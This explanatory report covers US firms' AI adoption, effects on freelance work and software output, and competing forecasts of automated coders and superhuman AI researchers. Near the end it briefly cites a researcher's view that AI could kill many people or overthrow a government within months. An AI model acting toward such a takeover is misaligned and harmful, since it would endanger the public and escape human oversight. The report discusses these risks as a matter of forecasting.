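Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the share of all firms with employees that had done so at 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. The figure for the two weeks to 1 November is 25.0%, but by then, following an executive order, the Bureau had reworded the question to ask about "Super Intelligence".

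An earlier change of wording had a much larger effect. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services", as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% answered yes in September 2025. By February 2026, about 30% answered yes to the broader question. Much of this apparent jump in use probably came from the new wording.

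On the same question, firms' use of AI has grown steadily and fairly slowly. The share using AI rose by 0.44 in log-odds between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, or 0.042 a month. The best RLI score rose by 0.27 a month over roughly the same period, more than six times as fast. At 0.042 a month, half of US firms would be using AI by the end of 2028.

Large companies are further ahead, but their use of agents is growing at a similar pace. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. That is an increase of 0.59 in log-odds, or 0.049 a month.

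Firms also tell the Census Bureau whether they expect to be using AI in six months, and their forecasts have been good. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that 22% of firms surveyed in the winter of 2025–26 expected to be using AI six months later, almost exactly the share the Bureau found in July. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match in the first half of 2025. More recently, use may have slightly exceeded firms' expectations. In surveys up to May, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI in six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the actual figure six months later was 25%. Most firms seem to follow plans they made months earlier rather than react to each new model.

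Surveys that count people give higher figures than surveys that count firms, because large firms use AI more. In late 2025, 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people said they used generative AI for work.

But a firm that uses AI may use it only lightly and see little effect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

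### What has happened to freelance work?

Freelance markets should respond to better AI sooner than other workplaces. Jobs are short, and a client who wants to try an agent doesn't have to lay anyone off. Hui, who studied Upwork after ChatGPT's release, chose freelancers partly because "there is little friction in this marketplace", according to WashU Olin's *Study: AI tools cause a decline in freelance work and income* (2023).

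Even here, the measured effect is modest. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They measured each type of work's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time or less. Photography scored 2%, accounting 20% and legal translation 80%. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, contracts in the most exposed categories fell by about 7% relative to a category with no exposure. In the last year of data, the gap was 9.6%.

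The true effect may be larger, because Siddiq and Zhang couldn't see freelancers who had closed their accounts. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes another study, which compared 1.4 million job listings on a freelance platform. It found that by July 2023, demand for easily automated jobs had fallen 21% relative to demand for jobs with more manual work. That study counted listings and Siddiq and Zhang counted contracts, so the smaller figure doesn't mean the effect has shrunk.

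Siddiq and Zhang also found that freelancers' qualifications, experience and reputation became worse predictors of how much work they got, while price became a slightly better one. They think AI may be making freelancers more interchangeable. If so, AI is changing this market partly through the freelancers who use it, and a client can benefit from a better model without using an agent.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares the kinds of work people do with ChatGPT with the kinds they post on Upwork. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, so their employers have an interest in the results. Of 63 categories of work, 43 either had heavy ChatGPT use and lost share on Upwork or had light use and gained share, as we would expect if people were replacing freelancers with ChatGPT. Posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as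 posts overall.

Of the other 20 categories, six gained share despite heavy ChatGPT use, and 14 lost share despite light use. AI can also create work for freelancers. Fixed-price projects involving AI had budgets about 52% higher than other projects in the same category and month, apparently because the projects were larger. Hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher.

Some firms have cut back much more sharply. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) studied customers of Ramp, a company that manages business spending. Among firms that had hired through freelance marketplaces in early 2022, the share of total spending that went to those marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. The share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

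Stevens estimates that the firms most reliant on freelancers spent only 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance work. Moderately reliant firms spent 30 cents more. Neither figure includes the cost of the engineers and infrastructure that firms may need to make AI useful. Stevens chose firms that were hiring freelancers in early 2022, and some of them would have stopped even without AI. Most of the AI spending across these firms must have had purposes other than replacing freelancers, since it was over four times their entire earlier spending on freelancers.

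None of these studies can show what happened after the RLI's largest gains, because their data end by mid-2026. On Upwork, video and animation was still gaining share in the first half of 2026.

### More code, but not much more software

Programmers adopted AI unusually quickly. By the end of 2024, AI was helping write about a third of new software functions in the United States, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. But much less of the extra code AI helped produce reached users than we might expect.

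Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. This table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

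| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think this is because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when it is ready. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for a person's time. A simple formula with that elasticity and equal weights for both inputs is:

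output = (½ × AI work⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the AI's work raises output by 21%, and unlimited AI work raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are just for illustration, but any positive weight on human work puts a ceiling on output, like the one on the kitchen designer's output.

Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps on four marketplaces had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release hadn't. The extra apps might be poor, or good ones might take longer to find users. These figures leave out software that companies build for themselves, where the benefits could be larger.

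### Could agents spread faster than earlier technologies?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because people and organisations change slowly no matter how fast the technology improves. Their example is factory electrification. Owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, so the main productivity gains came nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

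Firms might be able to adopt agents without so much redesign, because a manager can give an agent a brief, some files and feedback, much as they would with a new employee. Firms that already use an agent can also switch to a better model with very little effort.

The best evidence that this is happening is AI companies' revenue. Wiblin reports that Anthropic was earning $47 billion a year by May 2026, after growing for five and a half months at a rate that would multiply revenue by 85 in a year. At that rate, revenue rose almost eightfold in those months (85^(5.5/12) = 7.7). The company's gross margin on running its models had also risen from 38% to over 70% in a year, so it wasn't simply selling at a loss. Growth this fast can't last, because another year of it would take Anthropic's revenue to about $4 trillion a year.

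During the same months, the share of US firms using AI rose only from 17.8% to 20.6%. The number of customers probably rose far less than eightfold, so most of the new revenue must have come from customers who already used some AI and either spent much more or switched from competitors. Revenue also includes what customers pay for failed attempts, so it doesn't measure how much useful work they get.

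Revenue growth is therefore strong evidence that keen users can expand their use within months, but much weaker evidence that ordinary firms will reorganize quickly. On that question, the surveys and the GitHub data fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better.

### Where would a jump in ability show up first?

The best test so far is December 2025, when coding agents became good enough to change many programmers' minds about them. Anthropic's revenue began growing rapidly almost at once. The share of firms using AI hardly moved at first, reaching 18.9% by early March, but its growth later sped up. It rose 2.5 percentage points in the five months to mid-April and 4.8 points in the next five and a half months. This could be a delayed response to better agents, but growth might have sped up without them.

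A sudden jump in ability can look like a gradual rise in use if firms adopt agents slowly. Suppose 20% of firms use agents, and a new model suddenly makes agents worthwhile for 60%. If 5% of the firms that could benefit but haven't started begin using agents each month, use will reach 22% after one month, 31% after six and 38% after a year. The 5% is invented, but any slow rate would produce a gradual rise.

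Fable 5.2's jump on the RLI should therefore appear first as higher spending on agents by existing customers, and then as a drop in freelance posts for the kinds of work it can now do. If posts for video and design have not fallen by the end of 2027, either clients are slow to switch even where it is easy, or passing an RLI project is a poor measure of what they want from a freelancer.

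## What dates do forecasters give, and why do they differ?

Forecasts published in 2026 put general AI anywhere from 2027 to 2050 or later. The dates differ partly because forecasters are predicting different milestones, but also because they disagree about how much each advance in AI will speed up the next.

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. That was the year the team thought most likely, but their median estimates were somewhat later, and many readers took the title as a prediction. Someone can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think it will probably happen later.

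The group now forecasts three main milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so capable that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A top-expert AI is at least as good as the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

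### From a time horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) still used METR's time horizons to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. The forecasters estimate how fast the horizon is doubling and choose the horizon that an automated coder would need. They convert that horizon into effective compute, then simulate when a company will have that much.

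We can make a rough forecast without the simulation. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes in November 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, thinks an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one year. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 120,000 minutes, which is 4,444 times as long and takes 12.1 doublings to reach. At Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling, the automated coder would arrive 48.5 months later, in December 2029.

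This table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions:

| Time per doubling | Horizon needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | Early 2032 |
| 4 months | 3 years | Mid-2030 |
| 4 months | 1 year | December 2029 |
| 4 months at first, then 10% less each time | 1 year | April 2028 |

Kokotajlo used the inputs in the top row until April and those in the third row afterwards. Most of the change comes from the shorter doubling time. His actual medians were earlier, late 2029 before the April update and mid-2028 after it, because progress can speed up in the full model.

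In the bottom row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Even infinitely many doublings would then take only 40 months (4 / 0.1), so agents would pass every possible horizon by March 2029. Requiring a horizon of three years instead of one would delay the automated coder by just two months. The 10% is our own example, but forecasters disagree strongly about how quickly doubling times will shorten.

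Forecasters also set the required horizon by judgement. Kokotajlo cut it from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. His colleague Eli Lifland used a doubling time of 4.5 months, and his median date for the automated coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

### Using coding speed and revenue instead

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they didn't know which time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. So they added two methods, and gave the most weight to one based on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI's help.

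An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August, the remainder's doubling time at five months, and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028, close to his earlier answer.

The starting uplift is uncertain, but it affects the forecast date less than one might expect. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value. METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Even starting from 1.04 would move the date only to spring 2030.

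A sudden jump in capability can distort this method's forecasts, so Lifland and colleagues corrected for one. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means that uplift above 1 was doubling every two months. But the later survey followed Claude Mythos, which was ahead of Anthropic's trend. Lifland and colleagues recalculated the growth as if Mythos had arrived on trend, and got a doubling time of about 3.5 months. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the two-month doubling time gives May 2027 and the corrected one gives November 2027, so treating the jump as a lasting trend would have made the forecast six months too early.

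The other new method starts from revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The forecasters guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn, then work out when AI will reach the matching ECI score. This method can go wrong if revenue grows for reasons other than capability, such as a company using more of its chips to serve customers.

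Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since he chose the inputs for all three methods. The group admits that its members may have favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views.

The forecasters then adjust the results by hand. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model. An earlier version of the model gave December 2028 for a similar coding milestone, while he said 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. For Brendan Halstead, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

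The model explicitly includes AI's help with AI research. In August the group added the time companies need to train a new AI model before they benefit from better algorithms, which made very sudden take-offs less likely. But the model doesn't treat a much larger base model as a separate event. Halstead warned that the forecast might miss above-trend progress in 2026 if companies had a backlog of gains from pretraining.

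These forecasts also assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible. A forecaster who expects governments to intervene should choose later dates, even if they agree with everything in the model.

### What changed forecasters' minds in early 2026?

In January, Wiblin was explaining why many people's timelines had grown longer. At that point he would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027, could imagine it in 2028 and found it plausible for 2029 or 2030. By July he had moved each of these dates about a year earlier, a change he considers typical of people who follow AI closely.

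He gives five reasons for expecting AGI sooner. Useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed, and AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone expected. Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, Mythos came three months early, and longer thinking turned out to cost less than he had believed. A reason for expecting AGI later was that agents were still bad at messy work.

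He doesn't list the growth in METR's time horizons among his reasons. The horizons had doubled every four months, as he expected, so they didn't change his forecast. Someone who had expected a slowdown should have changed their forecast a lot after seeing the same data.

Wiblin was also unsure how to interpret a result from May, when an OpenAI model disproved a famous mathematical conjecture about distances between points by working methodically through possible approaches. He would have been more impressed by a sudden insight. Companies don't directly train models to have these, so he thought one might show a deeper understanding that would carry over to other research.

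In March, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then working for the US government, wrote that forecasters no longer had strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI wasn't coming soon and were "flying blind". He thought existing trends were consistent with it arriving in one to four years.

When the best agents failed at tasks that took people an hour, their failures were a good reason to doubt that AI would soon take over research. Once agents exceed the range of METR's test, forecasters can no longer use it to support that doubt. Without this reason to rule out 2027, they should give it a higher probability, but that doesn't make it the most likely date.

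### Why did forecasts jump in November?

The largest revision came after METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a superhuman AI researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

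They estimated that AI's help alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. METR estimated that the rate of progress had risen by 90% and that AI caused about 80% of the increase, which gives about the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). In Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, a speed-up this large by November had a less than 4% chance.

The group then tried several ways of estimating when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

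| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which ideas to pursue) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in researchers' self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does with little help | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
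| Keep only simulations in which AI has already sped up progress 1.7 times | February 2027 |

Most of the estimates rely heavily on data from Anthropic, so although they look consistent, they could share the same errors. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if the recent pace was partly a one-off jump, several of the dates will be too early.

The February date is especially fragile. To get it, the group threw out every simulation that didn't match METR's finding, which in Kokotajlo's case means more than 96% of them. A model that gave such a low probability to what happened may have a deeper flaw, and the remaining simulations would share it. The date also moved later when the group added the requirement that simulations have a speed-up of 1.2 times in May. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

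A faster pace explains only part of Lifland's revision. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes Lifland as saying that his median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. If we take "about 2030" to mean the middle of that year, it was 3.6 years away in November. Progress at 1.7 times the expected pace would shorten that to 2.1 years, which gives December 2028. To reach 2027, Lifland must also expect further acceleration or think that AI is closer to the milestone than he had believed. The group's simulations include both. In a typical one that matches METR's finding, AI's research taste had already caught up with a median researcher's by September.

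METR's report gives some support for further acceleration. According to The Indian Express, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR also found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

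Lorica says METR thought that factors other than AI's help had probably played a larger role in late 2025, so AI can't explain the whole year's acceleration. If AI still caused 80% of the speed-up, using METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times, which includes other companies' models, would reduce AI's share from 1.7 times to 1.3. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in a statement printed by ETV Bharat that METR doesn't think AI can yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

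thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also thinks many forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a similar acceleration. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a document published six weeks before METR's report.

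Christiano, who had since joined OpenAI's board, went much further, seeing a "reasonable chance" of a world in which AI kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government within six months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article calls this an outlier. Even in the AI safety community, most people think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

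The forecasts revised in November provide only a few independent pieces of evidence. The forecasters belong to a small community and read one another's work, and most were reacting to the same heavily redacted report. If METR's estimate turns out to be too high, many of their dates will move later together.

### The case for later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, got a very different answer in spring 2026. Its panel gave a median date of 2050 for general AI, assuming it arrives before 2100. This assumption makes the date earlier than an ordinary median. If an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that general AI won't arrive this century, their ordinary median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), not 50%.

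A survey median doesn't include an explicit model of jumps. Some panellists may expect a sudden breakthrough and others decades of steady progress, but we can't tell from the median how much either group affected it.

In early 2025, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* argued that AGI would arrive early only if progress came in jumps. It defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs. The essay said this was hard to imagine before the end of 2028 without at least one breakthrough a year as important as the first reasoning models. Some of these breakthroughs were expected to involve continual learning or messy tasks.

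By that test, early AGI still looks unlikely, since there has been no breakthrough in continual learning. But the essay also describes a slow scenario, in which agents remain unreliable and people are still waiting for "the Year of the Agent" well past 2030. The coding agents of December 2025 make that scenario look much too pessimistic, and suggest that AI may need fewer breakthroughs than the essay assumed.

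Wiblin still sees a real chance that AGI will take until the mid-2030s. Besides his doubts about messy work and computing power, he points out that nobody knows how many skills an AI needs to improve itself without human help. Self-improvement might require a brilliant researcher's insight, or many fast but mediocre AI researchers might be enough. Current models may also lack important abilities that are hard to train, such as learning from very few examples or handling situations unlike any in their training.

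The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of evidence should reduce its uncertainty on average, but the range of plausible dates could widen if AI turned out to be further away than expected. Computing power and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly in later years, so the same amount of progress would take longer.

### How accurate have the forecasts been?

The AI Futures Project regularly compares reality with its *AI 2027* scenario. In April 2026 it estimated that AI was progressing about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August its estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. It calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace.

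The scores behind these averages vary widely. According to Second Thoughts, the group's own scoring put AI's boost to research at only 17% of the predicted level, while revenue at the leading AI companies was at 80%. The 65% figure mostly reflected other measures, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. In a reply, the group said revenue had since overtaken its prediction.

After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues concluded that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, although a closely related measure had been the furthest behind in spring. Some of this change came from faster progress and some from replacing their own estimate with METR's. A score for the scenario's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how well anyone can measure AI's effect on research.

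Some of the scenario's political and social predictions have been less accurate. By August, Lifland and colleagues saw no sign that China had consolidated its AI projects, which the scenario predicted for mid-2026. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI.

Kokotajlo had an earlier forecasting success with a scenario he wrote years before *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of what followed. The blog's writer, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so his verdict isn't independent.

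In March 2025, Anthropic made a bolder forecast, telling the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for weeks. Ryan Greenblatt gave this a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in late 2025. He thought it would probably require a breakthrough large enough to break the existing trend, and that these happen about once a decade. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the 16 months to March 2027 is 12%, and it might still be too small or come too late to produce powerful AI by then.

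Greenblatt also worked out that if Anthropic was right, by September 2026 AI should usually succeed at engineering tasks that take a decent human engineer many months. But in October, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed only 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The tasks and companies differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large enough to make Anthropic's date look much too early.

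Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025. In mid-2026 the share was still about 80% even at Anthropic, so he was at least nine months too early.

Greenblatt's forecasts were too cautious in some ways. He expected METR's 50% time horizon to reach 16 hours by the end of 2026 if the trend continued, but by July the best agents were often completing tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours. Greenblatt also expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts have also underestimated gains on AI benchmarks.

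So Anthropic expected faster progress than occurred, while several outside forecasters expected slower progress. These results are weak evidence about a date like 2050, because experts can underestimate how quickly AI will master benchmarks and still be right that it will take decades to master everything else.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

This table groups the forecasts by milestone. The last column shows how each forecaster deals with jumps or acceleration.

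| Milestone | Forecaster and date of forecast | Expected arrival | Role of jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Explicit model of feedback |
| Automated coder | Lifland, April 2026 | Mid-2030 | Explicit model of feedback |
| Automated AI research | Wiblin, July 2026 | Imaginable in 2027, plausible in 2028 | Occasional jumps from larger models |
| Automated AI research | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 2027 | Explicit model of feedback |
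| Automated AI research | thezvi, November 2026 | Just under 50% in 2027 | Feedback, without a model of his own |
| Nearly all remote or cognitive work | Redwood Research, late 2025 | More likely than not by late 2035 | Rare breakthroughs, plus feedback |
| Nearly all remote or cognitive work | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Explicit model of feedback |
| Nearly all remote or cognitive work | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | No explicit model |

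The forecasts for automated AI research are only about a year apart. OpenAI has a similar target. It says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express, though a company's target isn't a probability estimate. The forecasters are mostly people who follow AI closely and take feedback seriously, so their agreement isn't a consensus among experts.

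In the comments on *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), a copy of the April forecast, one forecaster at first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking their numbers, they found they were close to Lifland on both milestones, but expected the automated coder sooner than he did and the top-expert AI later.

For nearly all cognitive work, however, forecasts differ by more than 20 years even when they use nearly the same milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone is AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is slightly lower than the AI Futures Project's standard of matching the very best experts. If the definitions were the only difference, the institute's panel should give an earlier date than the AI Futures Project, but its date is decades later.

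Much of this gap probably comes from different views about what happens after AI takes over AI research. thezvi expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to AI that can do all other cognitive work. Suppose the remaining improvements would take human researchers 20 years. If automation makes progress 20 times as fast, they take one year, but if a shortage of chips limits the speed-up to twofold, they take ten. Two forecasters could therefore agree that AI will take over AI research in 2028 and still disagree by nine years about when it will be able to do all other cognitive work.
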